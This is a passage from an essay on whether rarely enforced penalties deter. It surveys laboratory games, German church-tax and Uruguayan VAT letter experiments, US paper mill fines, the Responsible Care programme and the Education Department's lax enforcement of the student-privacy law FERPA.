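However, Rockenbach and Wolff (2017) point out that punishment in such games is typically heaviest in the early rounds, so most of these players had probably seen or suffered some by the later ones. The experiment suggests that a sanction can fall into disuse after people have learned to expect it, but leaves open whether a sanction that nobody has ever seen used would work as well.

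Rockenbach and Wolff also object that the usual game leaves out the lasting effects of punishment, because a punished player begins the next round with a full set of tokens. They imagine a band of hunters who punish a shirker. The punishment saps the energy of both the shirker and the punisher, so the next day's catch is smaller and everybody is weaker the day after that. Heavy punishment at the start could then wipe out the long-run gains. A regulator would face the same difficulty if its fine left a factory without the money to repair the equipment that caused the violation. Engelmann and Nikiforakis add that the 50-round game limited how players could punish, which may also have made the result look more favourable.

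*Unobserved punishment supports cooperation* describes a public good game in which the researchers withheld the results of the punishment stage, so players chose their contributions without knowing whether anyone had been punished. Cooperation did not collapse, and both punishment and payoffs were slightly higher than in a game where players saw the punishments at once. General deterrence usually works through news of penalties, but here that news was apparently unnecessary. However, players could make a good guess at what others would do because they knew how annoyed they themselves were with people who held back, and a firm has no comparable insight into a regulator.

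### Fines too small to deter

Tyran and Feld (2002), in *Why People Obey the Law*, used a public good game to test whether a fine can work when it is too small to make compliance profitable. The players were 102 students at the University of St Gallen, who played once, anonymously, in groups of three. Each player had 20 points, and each point put into the group account gave all three members half a point. A player who contributed all 20 points therefore got 10 back, a loss of 10 compared with keeping them.

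The rule was to contribute everything, and anyone who contributed less paid a fine. In one version the fine was 4 points, so a selfish player would rather pay it than give up 10. In another it was 14, so even a selfish player would contribute. The researchers imposed these rules on 42 of the students and let the other 60 decide by majority vote whether to adopt them.

| Average contribution, as a share of what players had | No fine | Fine of 4 | Fine of 14 |
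|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers imposed the rule | 30% | 38% | 93% |
| Players voted on the rule | 15–22%, after rejecting a fine | 64% | 96% |

Under the imposed fine of 14 points, only 3 of the 42 players had to pay. A severe penalty can therefore go almost unused because nearly everybody obeys. This part of the experiment isolates the effect of fear quite well, but every violator was certain to pay, whereas enforcement of a dormant sanction is uncertain. If the chance of paying had been less than 10 in 14, or about 71 per cent, a selfish player would have done better to break the rule.

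Imposing the small fine raised contributions by eight percentage points, which may have been due to chance. When players voted the same fine in, contributions were 64 per cent. This does not seem to be because cooperative people vote for fines and would have contributed anyway. Players who had voted against the small fine contributed 68 per cent when it passed and 23 per cent when it failed, much like those who had voted for it. The vote changed what players expected of the other two members, from contributions of about 25 per cent if neither had supported the fine to about 95 per cent if both had. It worked as a signal of what others would do, and fear of losing 4 points had little effect.

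Tyran and Feld (2006) reached the same conclusion in the published version, *Achieving Compliance when Legal Sanctions are Non-deterrent*. Attempts to repeat the result have produced mixed findings. Students and workers in China contributed most when the researchers imposed the rule, and the difference was due to the participants who most valued accepting authority. In another laboratory game, voting had no clear effect on how well a weak fine worked, although the fine usually worked better when players could also punish each other. A weak legal fine can also lead players to leave punishment to the law. Where researchers observed this, compliance still rose, and at a lower cost.

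It seems safest to say that a weak penalty can help if people take it as a sign that others will comply. Expressive theories of law predict this coordinating effect. Whether people take the penalty that way seems to depend on who adopted it and on local habits.

### A tax that nobody enforced

Willing compliance is hard to study with real taxes, because much compliance is unavoidable. *From the lab to the field* (2016), a review of tax experiments, observes that most employees cannot decide whether to evade, because employers withhold tax from their wages. Researchers could observe willing compliance much more clearly with a small German tax.

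In one large metropolitan area of Bavaria, Protestant church members owe their local church between €5 and €100 a year, depending on income. They work out the amount themselves and transfer it. The law allows the church to check their figures against state tax records, which would expose every evader, but the church had never done so. Dwenger, Kleven and colleagues (2014) obtained those records for *Extrinsic and Intrinsic Motivations for Tax Compliance*, so they could compare what members paid with what they owed. In 2012 they also had the church send almost 40,000 members one of 13 randomly assigned versions of its annual letter.

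Among members who received the usual letter, about 21 per cent paid at least what they owed, and most of the rest paid nothing. By then, the church had gone many years without using its power to catch evaders.

The fifth of members who paid might have done so because they wrongly believed that the church checked. To test this, the researchers stated in some of the letters that nobody verified members' figures. People who had been paying in full continued to do so. Those who had been evading paid slightly less, but the average shortfall across all members changed by less than one percentage point, which means that most members had already understood that the rule was unenforced.

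Of the fifth who paid, over half paid exactly what the law prescribed. Someone motivated only by charity has no particular reason to give €25 just because that is the legal amount, so Dwenger and colleagues take this as evidence that people felt a duty to obey the law. The finding fits badly with the usual economic model, in which people weigh the consequences of breaking a norm against their other interests (Hoeft, Kurschilgen and Mill, 2025, *Norms as obligations*).

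Other members received letters announcing that the church would check one member in ten, one in five or one in two. The average shortfall among previous evaders fell by about 3 per cent, with no detectable difference between those told 10 per cent and those told 50. The church carried out the checks but charged nobody a penalty, so any members who reacted out of fear must have imagined one.

The researchers isolated the effect of fearing a check by comparing these letters with an otherwise identical letter that promised no checks. Making the old letter shorter and clearer, with the deadline and the rates on the front page, also reduced evaders' shortfall by about 3 per cent. If the researchers had compared the threatening letters with the old one instead, they would have mistaken much of the effect of clarity for an effect of fear.

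The threat had a stronger effect when the risk of a check depended on how much a member paid than when it was the same for everyone. The church said that it would check half of those who paid €10 or less and none of those who paid more. Fewer members then paid €10 or less, and more paid just over €10. Members had responded in much the same way to a 10 per cent risk and a 50 per cent one, but they responded readily once they could see how to escape the risk. Braithwaite's Texas ranger relied on something similar, since each man in the mob knew exactly how to avoid being shot.

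Members who had been paying in full or more did not cut their payments when the church announced checks. Dwenger and colleagues concluded in their 2016 article that fear did not weaken the wish to comply.

Some letters offered payers the chance of a reward, either a cash prize or public thanks in a newspaper. J-PAL's *The Role of Extrinsic and Intrinsic Motivations for Tax Compliance in Germany*, a summary of the experiment, reports that members who already gave more than they owed became more generous, while evaders became about 16 per cent less likely to increase their payments. The researchers attribute this to rewards making a tax look voluntary. If they are right, an authority that stresses that its programme is voluntary may please the firms that would have complied anyway and give the others an excuse not to comply.

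The figure of one in five is specific to this tax and these people. The sums were small, the money stayed mostly in the parish, and members who objected could leave the church. The Catholic Church in Germany collects a levy as though it were a donation, although it is legally a tax. *Do norms on contribution behavior affect intrinsic motivation* (2016) reports a related experiment in which telling people about the levy's legal status had different effects depending on how strongly they had been motivated to give.

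### Letters that frighten without informing

Like the church members, businesses in Uruguay were indifferent to the stated risk, though they had far more money at stake. For *Tax Audits as Scarecrows* (2017), Bérgolo, Ceni and colleagues worked with the national tax authority, which sent letters to 20,440 small and medium-sized firms in 2015. The firms in the main sample paid an average of about $11,800 a year in taxes. They owed value added tax (VAT), and because their invoices were on paper, the authority could detect most evasion only through an audit.

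About 2,000 Uruguayan firms received a letter from the tax authority with general tax information. About 10,000 received the same letter plus a paragraph on the probability of an audit and the usual penalty for evasion. Since both groups heard from the tax authority, comparing them removes the effect of a reminder. In the following year, the firms told about audits paid 6.3 per cent more VAT. If firms had been evading about 26 per cent of the tax, as an earlier estimate suggested, evasion fell by roughly a quarter. Another version of the letter listed the schools, police cars and doctors' hours that the country could afford if people evaded less. It had a smaller effect and may have had none.

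The information about audits worked, apparently mainly through fear, but the firms did not behave as Becker's model predicts. On average, the letters gave an audit probability of 11.7 per cent over three years and a penalty of 30.6 per cent on top of the unpaid tax. A firm that hid $100 of tax could therefore expect to lose about $15 (0.117 × $130.60), so an owner who cared only about average profit would hide all the tax they owed.

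The researchers also varied the figures, truthfully, by calculating each one from a random sample of 50 similar firms. The stated probability ranged from 2 to 25 per cent and the stated penalty from 15 to 68 per cent. The expected cost of hiding $100 was $2.30 at the lowest figures and $42 at the highest, but firms that read high figures paid no more than firms that read low ones. In a separate group of firms that the authority had already marked as high risk, half read that their chance of an audit in the next year was 25 per cent and half that it was 50 per cent, and this made no difference to what they paid either.

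In a survey nine months later, firms that had received no information about audits put the probability of one at 40.7 per cent on average, more than three times the true figure. The letters with audit statistics had reduced these estimates, but the firms that received them paid more tax. Bérgolo and colleagues conclude that the mention of an audit frightened owners into paying, whatever probability the letter gave. They considered whether the letters had merely reminded owners of audits, and thought that this could explain some of the findings but not all. The results suggest that Ayres and Braithwaite's imaginary taxpayer, who thinks of trouble with the tax office and drops the idea of cheating without estimating anything, is fairly realistic.

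The Uruguayan letters threatened a sanction that was in use, so they offer only limited evidence that a dormant one would deter. If people neglect probabilities, a very small probability might frighten them as much as a large one. But Uruguay's authority audited about one in nine firms over three years, and owners presumably knew somebody who had been audited. The lowest probability in any letter was 2 per cent, and the Bavarian members who read that the probability was zero believed it. The effect of the Uruguayan letters also faded. In the second year it was less than half as large and could have been chance. In an earlier experiment by the economist Dina Pomeranz, a letter about audits raised Chilean firms' VAT payments by 7.6 per cent, but the effect had practically vanished after 18 months.

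In Austria, Fellner, Sausgruber and Traxler (2013) tested letters to people suspected of evading the television licence fee. Receiving any letter strongly increased compliance compared with receiving none. Adding an explicit threat of detection and legal consequences produced a further, smaller increase. Moral appeals added nothing, and information about how many others paid helped only in places where people thought evasion was common. Any letter served as a reminder and also hinted that the authorities had the recipient's name, and the experiment cannot separate these two effects. The extra effect of the threat is better evidence that fear of punishment increased compliance. Bérgolo and colleagues list similar effects of enforcement messages in Denmark, Argentina and the United States, and several disappointing results for moral appeals.

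Telle's Norwegian importers are an exception, since a letter announcing many more audits did not improve their compliance with the rules on hazardous substances. Part of the reason may be that complying takes them more work. An importer of toys has to find out what is in the plastic, whereas a shopkeeper can pay more VAT by writing a larger number on a form.

### What happened when a token fine disappeared

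In *Is There an Expressive Function of Law?* (2007), Patricia Funk studied several Swiss cantons that abolished their token fines for not voting. Turnout fell, even though the fines had been too small to matter to most people's budgets.

Fear of losing the money can hardly explain this, and neither can the loss of a reminder, because citizens still knew when elections were held. Most likely, the fine signalled that voting was a duty, and abolishing it suggested that staying at home was now acceptable. This evidence is weaker than that from the letters in one respect, because the cantons chose when to abolish their fines, so the timing was not random. But it comes from the abolition of a real law, which experiments with letters cannot study.

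If removing an unused penalty reduced compliance, we could conclude that the penalty had been affecting behaviour, but not that anybody had been afraid of it.

### Why a threat can help or harm

Fehr and Rockenbach's trustees behaved worse under a threat, while the players in the 50-round games behaved better. Fehr and Rockenbach think this is because the investor who made the threat in the trust game kept the proceeds, whereas a player who punished a free-rider in the public good game spent his own money to the benefit of the whole group. Their figures support this explanation, since the threat did the most harm when the investor demanded the larger share. The church's donors did not take offence when they read that the church would check a share of its members "to ensure a fair tax collection". On this account, a regulator is unlikely to provoke firms by threatening a penalty to protect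 the public, but the risk is greater if firms think it wants revenue or publicity.

The size of the threat also matters. Suppose five firms in ten would comply out of goodwill and the other five only if complying is profitable. A weak threat that offends two of the willing firms and persuades none of the others reduces compliance from five firms to three. A stronger threat that offends the same two but persuades four of the unwilling firms raises it to seven. The four-unit fine in Bonn resembled the weak threat, because it was far smaller than the sums investors demanded. In St Gallen, the 14-point fine was large and certain enough to make goodwill irrelevant.

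People can also behave well under an unused penalty for opposite reasons. The players in the long games cooperated because they might be punished, while the trustees in Bonn cooperated because they knew they would not be. If an authority has a severe power but never mentions it, firms can believe either that they might be punished or that they won't be, which may be why inspectors so often keep their powers in the background. The Bavarian tax shows how such an arrangement can weaken. Once members had learned that the church never checked, they had nothing to fear, and goodwill alone led about one in five to pay in full.

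### From students and shopkeepers to large companies

The students in these experiments were playing for small sums. In Bonn, a trustee who sent back 12.5 units gave up about €3, and in St Gallen the players earned around $16 for 80 minutes. Because acting decently cost them so little, the experiments may exaggerate how far goodwill would go in a company that has to spend millions to comply. The students also knew how large the fine was and when they would have to pay it, whereas the main difficulty with a dormant sanction is that nobody knows these things.

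The Uruguayan firms had serious sums at stake, but they were small. Bérgolo and colleagues left out the very large taxpayers, partly because they feared that in a big firm the letter would never reach whoever made decisions about taxes. In a small business, the person who opens the letter also feels the threat, decides what to declare and pays any fine, whereas in a large company these may be four different people and the shareholders bear the loss. A tax department would probably not have overestimated the audit rate more than threefold, as the Uruguayan owners did, and its lawyers could easily discover that an agency had never used its most severe penalty. That would make a large company harder to deter with a penalty that is never used. But a compliance officer who expects to lose his job over a scandal may be more cautious than any owner, so we cannot assume that big firms are harder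 to deter.

The findings about duty are just as hard to apply to companies. The church members who paid exactly what they owed were following their own consciences and spending their own money, whereas a manager who feels the same obligation has to persuade colleagues and defend the expense. A large company can also contest a penalty in court, bargain over the terms or lobby for a different rule before it decides whether to obey. The students and church members had no realistic chance to do any of these.

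## Studies of companies: inspections, fines on others and voluntary programmes

### What a fine on one mill does to the others

Large American pulp and paper mills are a better guide than students or shopkeepers to how big companies react to penalties. The mills have to report their own discharges every month, so researchers can count violations that no inspector saw. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, used these reports to study how other mills respond after the authority fines one of them.

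The study followed 217 mills from 1988 to 1996. The mills answered to 23 authorities, most of them state agencies and the rest regional EPA offices. The study covered two pollutants that every mill produces: suspended solids, and organic waste that uses up a river's oxygen.

| Over nine years | Number |
|---|---|
| Violations | 423 |
| Inspections | 2,132 |
| Formal orders and notices without a fine | 44 |
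| Fines | 24 |

The fines ranged from $500 to $600,000 and averaged $48,000. Spread over all 423 violations, they come to about $2,700 each, a small sum for a paper mill.

Shimshack and Ward compared mills in the same state at different times, not mills in different states. Their statistical model estimated the probability of a violation in each month, allowing for inspections, formal orders, the season, the size of the mill and its earlier emissions. They then used the model to predict the violation rate with and without each fine.

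In the year after a fine, the probability of a violation fell by about 64 per cent at mills across the state. The estimated reduction in the second year was 27 per cent, which could have been due to chance. The fined mill improved hardly more than other mills in the state, so almost all of the effect was general deterrence. In a much cruder comparison, violation rates were 62 per cent lower in the years after fines than in other years.

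Formal orders without a fine had no detectable effect, even on the mills that received them. There were only 44 such orders, so the study could have missed a modest effect, but nothing in the results suggests they worked nearly as well as fines.

The main reason for caution is that authorities do not fine mills at random. If they fine mills after a bad spell, violations would probably have fallen anyway. But bad spells in these data lasted no more than about three months, while a fine came on average more than five months after the violation. It is harder to rule out that an authority became stricter in several ways at once. For example, a new agency head who fines one mill may also telephone the managers of the others, and the model did not account for such calls.

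Mills do not seem to have responded to a fine by hiding their violations. An employee who falsified a report risked prison, and in the year after a fine, mills reported about the same violation rate whether or not an inspector was present.

### What managers remember

A fine can deter other firms through fear only if their managers hear about it and conclude that they are in more danger than they thought. In *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior*, Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan (2005) checked whether both things happened. They picked eight serious cases that the EPA had announced in the second half of 2000 and telephoned 233 facilities in the same industries and states. In one case, an executive at a Denver electroplating firm had gone to prison after ignoring 56 warnings in ten years. In another, a steel company had agreed to a $9 million penalty.

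Only 42 per cent of the managers recognised the case from their own industry, but 89 per cent remembered a fine on some other company, and 31 per cent remembered a prison sentence. Their knowledge was vague. The median manager could think of eight fines in the whole country over the past year or two, although Louisiana alone had fined 31 companies in one year. Asked to guess the fine for a violation like the one in their industry's case, 68 per cent of those who gave a figure underestimated it by a factor of about ten.

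Even so, 63 per cent said that news of a penalty elsewhere had at some point led them to act. Most often they had reviewed their environmental programme, but about a third had put in new equipment. Managers who could describe particular cases were more likely to have acted, but those who rated the risk of detection and a fine as high were no more likely to have done so. This does not fit well with the theory that news of penalties works by raising the perceived risk.

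Thornton and colleagues think that for most firms the news has two other uses. It reminds managers who already intend to comply to check that they are doing so, and it reassures them that they are not foolish to spend money on compliance while competitors cheat. The managers' opinions of the penalties fit the second idea. About 85 per cent considered the penalty in their industry's case reasonable, and most of the others thought it too lenient.

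Chester Bowles, who ran American price controls during the Second World War, had a similar view of the public. He thought 20 per cent would obey any regulation, 5 per cent would try to evade it, and 75 per cent would comply as long as the authorities caught and punished the 5 per cent. If he was even roughly right, an authority that never punishes anyone could lose the compliance of most people.

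The paper mill results give some reason to doubt that fines on others work only by reminding companies of their duties. A formal order should remind a mill of its duties at least as well as a fine on another mill, yet Shimshack and Ward found no effect from orders. The financial penalty seems to have made the difference, either because it frightened the other mills or because it showed them that violators pay.

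Few of the managers in the survey took the most severe sanction seriously. Half thought there was no chance that environmental penalties would close a plant, and 85 per cent put the chance at 10 per cent or less. Managers who gave higher figures were more likely to have taken action, but this result came largely from the electroplaters and was not statistically significant without them.

Thornton and colleagues compare firms that comply simply because they know the rules to a driver in an unfamiliar city who obeys the speed limit, assuming that speeders are fined. A dormant sanction could deter through this assumption, but firms need some reason to make it. The managers were speaking more than 25 years after American authorities began seriously enforcing environmental law, and Thornton and colleagues warn that their findings are weak evidence about younger regulatory programmes, where news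 of penalties may matter more.

Managers pay closer attention to the likelihood of a fine when they are told what it is. *Environmental Management Responses to Punishment* reports a survey in which environmental managers at businesses regulated under the US Clean Water Act chose between hypothetical scenarios. They responded as strongly to a rise in the likelihood of a fine as to a rise in its size, much as Becker's formula predicts and unlike the Uruguayan firms. But the scenarios gave them the figures, whereas Thornton's managers had to rely on memory and remembered poorly. The survey choices also had no real consequences for the managers who made them.

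### Strict, fair and mixed enforcement

Nielsen and Parker (2009), in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, note that researchers had seldom tested the whole theory behind the enforcement pyramid. Their paper separates the theory into a tit-for-tat version and a restorative one, which puts more weight on treating the firm with respect and getting it to repair the harm.

Nielsen and Parker asked Australian businesses about their dealings with the competition and consumer authority, the ACCC. They found little sign that the ACCC practised tit-for-tat. Where it did, there was some evidence of better compliance behaviour but not of better attitudes. The restorative approach was associated with better attitudes but not better behaviour. In a companion article, Parker and Nielsen reported that seeing the ACCC as a threat had some influence on how businesses managed compliance.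 Only a minority saw it as both strong and fair, but those businesses did better in both compliance management and attitude.

This moderately supports Ayres and Braithwaite's theory, but the evidence comes from businesses' own accounts, and a firm that already manages compliance well is likely to have had more pleasant dealings with the regulator. More fundamentally, it is hard to test a theory about escalation on a regulator that seldom escalates.

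In their meta-analysis *What Works?*, Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues (2016) pooled 80 estimates from 58 studies of corporate crime. They sorted the estimates into four groups: laws, punitive sanctions, regulatory policies (which include inspections) and combinations of treatments. Among the single treatments, only regulatory policies significantly reduced offending by companies, and not in every type of study. Combinations had a more consistent effect, on individuals as well as companies.

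Punishment alone therefore has a weaker record than the paper mill findings might suggest. The two findings are compatible, because the mills were already reporting monthly and being inspected about once a year when the fines came, so their case resembles the combinations. But a study of a combination cannot show which part had the effect. Braithwaite (2016), in *In Search of Donald Campbell*, welcomed the number of useful studies the team had found but thought them limited for most of the tests. The research organisation 3ie rates its confidence in Schell-Busey and colleagues' review as low.

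### An industry programme that expelled nobody

Voluntary programmes show what companies do when they promise good conduct and nobody penalises them for falling short. The best-known study concerns Responsible Care, which the Chemical Manufacturers Association, an American trade group, created in 1989. The industry needed to repair its reputation after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990.

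King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), describe how the programme worked. Every member of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. The codes required firms to organise certain activities but set no targets for results. The pollution code called for continuing reductions in waste, which a firm could in practice satisfy by using less office paper. Each firm assessed its own progress annually, and its chief executive signed the report.

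The association's stated policy was to expel any company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never expelled one. Expulsion was therefore a dormant sanction that the industry had created itself. Firms that fell behind received offers of help, an approach that a member of the association's board called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

King and Lenox measured the programme's results with the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register in which American factories report their emissions of toxic chemicals. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of these firms were in the programme in 1990 and 160 by 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, because a pound of chlorine gas does far more harm than a pound of methanol. They then compared each facility with others of similar size making similar products.

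Firms were more likely to belong to the programme if they were large, well known or in a polluting industry, and if they polluted more than similar firms in the same industry. Because members already polluted more, a simple comparison of emissions would have made the programme look harmful even if it had no effect. King and Lenox instead compared rates of improvement, allowing for each firm's starting level, and found that members improved more slowly than non-members between 1990 and 1996.

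They also compared each firm with itself before and after it joined or left, which removes the effect of any lasting differences between firms. The gap was then no longer statistically significant. However, this test relied only on the few firms that joined or left after 1990.

A further comparison includes the years before the programme. After 1990, non-members cut their emissions faster than before, by about 11 percentage points a year. Members, who had belonged to the same association before it had a programme, sped up by only about 2 points. This comparison partly addresses self-selection, because a firm that was always dirty would have been dirty in both periods. But members may have made the easy improvements earlier, or may have reported their emissions more scrupulously.

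King and Lenox are cautious about concluding that Responsible Care made its members worse, and more confident that it brought no benefit relative to other firms. Meanwhile, the industry's total toxic emissions fell by nearly half, which Lenox attributed mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Chemical firms could improve a great deal without any being expelled, but their Responsible Care pledge added little.

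We also can't be sure that the missing penalty was to blame, because Responsible Care had no numerical targets or outside inspectors either, and any of the three might have made a difference. King and Lenox suspect that such programmes need informed outsiders who can both check and punish, and point to the American nuclear industry's scheme, which was backed by a government regulator. By 2002 the chemical industry had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification.

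### When firms keep a promise to police themselves

Research on Responsible Care compared firms that made a promise with firms that did not. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, asked which firms keep such a promise. They studied American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had committed to finding and correcting their own violations.

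Facilities were more likely to follow through on their commitments when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. Facilities that had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions were also more likely to follow through, while those with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can draw on firms' sense of obligation but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

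This seems encouraging for monitored voluntary compliance, because close monitoring helped and explicit threats did not. The finding about threats may partly reflect self-selection, however. A company that volunteers without being threatened probably cares more about compliance than one that volunteers under threat of prosecution, and it might have behaved better under any policy. Self-selection is less likely to explain the finding about monitoring, because regulators tend to monitor the worst firms most closely, which would make monitoring look less effective than it is.

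The firms that kept their promises most reliably were those with the least need to make them. An authority that relies on voluntary commitments may therefore get good results from most of an industry but very little from the firms that cause most of the problems.

### Whether inspections would be enough

Perhaps inspections make firms behave well and the penalties hardly matter. An inspector can point out a faulty valve that the manager would gladly have fixed, and a visit takes up the firm's time even if no fine follows. The meta-analysis, Short and Toffel, and the study of American mines all give this view some support. In the mines, higher fines did not improve safety until inspections also increased.

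The paper mills provide the best test of the idea, because Shimshack and Ward could estimate the effects of inspections and fines together. In the raw figures, mills that had received more inspections committed more violations, because authorities send inspectors to troublesome mills. After Shimshack and Ward corrected for this, an additional inspection reduced violations over the following year, but the effect had almost disappeared the year after.

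In the study's model, one fine anywhere in a state improved compliance at every mill there almost as much as three additional inspections of each mill. Inspections alone cannot account for the fall in violations after a fine, because the fine still had an effect when the number of inspections was held constant.

The findings for mills and mines seem to conflict, probably because the firms had different expectations to begin with. Paper mills sent in their own figures every month, and lying about them was a crime, so they could assume that the authority would learn of most violations. They did not know whether it would act on them, and a fine on a neighbour showed that it would. Mines could still hope that a violation would go unnoticed, so higher fines had little effect until inspectors came more often. If this is right, more inspections help most where detection is doubtful, while an occasional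 penalty helps most where firms expect the authority to detect violations but doubt that it will act.

Inspections alone may have less effect on large companies than on smaller ones. Gray and Shadbegian (2005), in *When and Why Do Plants Comply?*, studied paper mills in the 1980s and found that mills owned by larger firms responded less to inspections and more to other enforcement actions.

None of this research shows what inspections would achieve if no penalty existed. The operators of every inspected mill knew that the law provided for fines. The authorities also had to inspect each large mill at least once a year, so Shimshack and Ward could measure the effect of an extra visit but not the effect of inspecting at all.

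The evidence suggests that sanctions must be used from time to time to keep deterring companies. A fine had a large effect for a year and a doubtful one in the next, much as Dilme and Garrett's model of fading deterrence would predict. The fine need not be large or fall on the firm itself, but it seems to help if a nearby firm has been fined recently.

Yet most of the mills' compliance did not depend on a recent fine. Only eight of the 23 authorities imposed any fine for these two pollutants in nine years, but about 98 per cent of all the mills complied in an average month. A two-thirds fall in the remaining violations cuts the share of mills breaking the rules from about 2 in 100 to fewer than 1, a worthwhile gain but a small part of total compliance. The other 15 authorities had all taken enforcement action of some kind, and their mills' managers could read about fines in other states.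 These 15 come closer to having a dormant sanction than any other regulators in these studies, but Shimshack and Ward do not report their mills' compliance separately.

State agencies imposed one fine for every 14 violations, and the mills they regulated averaged 1.7 violations each over the nine years. The EPA's regional offices imposed one fine for every 62 violations, and their mills averaged 2.8. We would expect this difference if fines deter, but the two groups of mills were in different places and may have differed in many other ways.

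## The student-privacy law FERPA and the threat to withdraw federal funds

Congress passed the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act in 1974 and attached two conditions to federal education money. A school must let parents inspect their child's education records within 45 days of a request, and must not release them to outsiders without a parent's written consent. Both rights pass to the student at 18 or on entering college. The law covers every school, school district and college that receives money from the Education Department, including nearly all public schools and most colleges.

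An education record is anything a school keeps that relates directly to a student, such as a transcript or disciplinary file. The Congressional Research Service's *The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA)* (2026), a legal guide for members of Congress, lists many exceptions to the consent rule. A school may share records with staff who need them, with companies that run its software, and with almost anyone who can help in an emergency. A college may publish the outcome when it finds that a student committed a violent crime. Most of these exceptions allow a school to release information but don't require it to.

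### From a complaint to the loss of funds

A case normally begins when a parent or adult student writes to the Education Department's privacy office. The office investigates and sends its findings to both sides. If the violation came from a school policy or practice, the office also lists the steps the school must take and gives it a reasonable time to take them. If the school still does not comply, the Secretary of Education can withhold further payments, seek an order to stop the practice, or end the school's eligibility for federal education money.

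The Secretary of Education may end funding only after deciding that "compliance cannot be secured by voluntary means". The Supreme Court has said that a school can keep its funding as long as it complies substantially with the law. A school that leaks one student's file and then corrects its procedures is therefore very unlikely to lose its funds.

The Secretary of Education has no power to fine a school. In Ayres and Braithwaite's terms, FERPA's enforcement pyramid has persuasion at the base, a catastrophic loss of federal funds at the top and little in between. The main intermediate step is a lawsuit by the Justice Department, which has seldom brought one. In one such case, a federal appeals court in 2002 upheld an order barring Miami University, in Ohio, from releasing student disciplinary records.

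### Why students cannot sue

For a time, schools also risked being sued by their own students. An official at Gonzaga University, in Washington State, heard allegations of sexual misconduct against a student who hoped to become a teacher. Without his knowledge or consent, she reported them to the state agency that certifies teachers. He sued, and a jury awarded him more than $1.1 million, including $450,000 for the violation of FERPA.

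In *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002), the Supreme Court threw out the damages awarded under FERPA. It held that Congress had not clearly given individuals a right under the law that they could enforce in court. The ruling left the Education Department, with occasional help from the Justice Department, as almost the only enforcer.

The ruling removed a penalty that people had been willing to use. A student who has lost a career has a strong reason to sue and need not worry about how the award will affect other students, whereas an official who cuts off a university's funds harms thousands of people who did nothing wrong. The ruling would have made a good natural experiment, but nobody counted improper disclosures before or after it.

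The lack of private suits also left schools less sure of what FERPA requires. The Congressional Research Service notes that without them, courts seldom interpret the law in cases brought to enforce it against schools.

Students and parents still have some protection from other laws. Nearly all states have at least one student-privacy law, according to Ogletree Deakins, and software suppliers usually promise in their contracts to follow FERPA. A school that takes good care of its records may do so for these reasons rather than because of the federal threat.

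### Half a century without a withdrawal

*Inspector General Blasts Ed. Dept. on FERPA Enforcement* (Herold, 2018) reported that the department had never cut off a school's funds for violating FERPA. The department had also never banned a software supplier or other outside party from accessing student records, a penalty that lasts at least five years. Both were still true in 2025, more than fifty years after the law was passed.

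The department had plenty of complaints to act on. In an audit published in November 2018, its inspector general found 285 open investigations as of September 2017, nearly a third of them more than two years old. That fiscal year, the office had formally closed about two dozen cases, which had taken more than two years on average. It had finished another 31, but managers held the paperwork for as long as eight months. Even counting both groups, the open cases amounted to roughly five years' work at that pace.

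The office could not readily tell the auditors how many complaints it had received in the previous three years. It was short of staff, and when it was allowed to hire five more people in 2015, it assigned most of them to training and advice. The inspector general concluded that the office was failing its legal duty to enforce FERPA.

One of the slowest cases involved Agora Cyber Charter School, an online school in Pennsylvania that required its 8,000 students to give up their FERPA rights in order to enrol. The policy was formal and public, yet the department took five years to resolve the complaint. Amelia Vance, a privacy specialist, told Herold that people had come to assume FERPA was "toothless".

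The office had improved by the time the inspector general, Sandra Bruce (2022), described its methods in a letter to Congress. It had greatly reduced the backlog and could now say how many complaints it had and how old they were. It was settling about a third of open complaints informally, for example by helping a parent and a school agree on access to a file. If a school had released a record by accident, the office often just helped the school improve its procedures. The office also answered about 3,000 questions a year, and its staff made 16 visits to schools and education agencies in fiscal year 2021.

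Ogletree Deakins describes the department's aim as "voluntary, monitored compliance", but the office did little monitoring. Its director told Bruce that FERPA does not require the office to monitor schools and relies on complaints. The office had 11 caseworkers for the whole country, and had itself started only two of the investigations in progress. It would have missed much of what happened in schools where nobody complained.

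The threat to withdraw funds is also hard to carry out. An expert quoted by the Bangor Daily News (2025) said the department had typically worked with schools because taking away their money would harm the students the law protects. Braithwaite made much the same point about taking a television station off the air.

Most of the violators in these files had presumably corrected the problem or were still waiting for a decision, so we can't infer that a school could safely have defied the department. The *n* in the 3/*n* bound should include only schools that refused to correct a violation, and nobody has published that number.

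### Careless schools and over-cautious colleges

Schools certainly break the law, and besides Agora, some of the evidence comes from their contracts with software companies. *Privacy and Cloud Computing in Public Schools* (2013), by the legal scholar Joel Reidenberg and his colleagues at Fordham University, examined agreements from a national sample of school districts. Fewer than 25 per cent of the agreements stated why the district was sharing student data, and fewer than 7 per cent restricted the company from selling the data or using it for marketing. FERPA generally requires a district to keep direct control of data it shares this way, so many of these districts were probably not meeting its conditions. These gaps suggest that the fear of losing federal funds had not made the districts very careful about their contracts, though they do not show that any company misused the data.

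At the same time, colleges often withhold information that FERPA allows them to release. The law gives them a reason to, because a college breaks no FERPA rule by refusing a journalist's request but risks, at least on paper, all its federal money by releasing the wrong document. Suppose a university receives $200 million a year in federal student aid and its lawyer puts the chance of losing a year's aid over one disclosure at one in a million. The expected loss is then $200, which is more than most universities think they gain by answering a reporter. A threat too remote to make a school district rewrite its contracts can still make a college refuse a request, because the college loses almost nothing by refusing.

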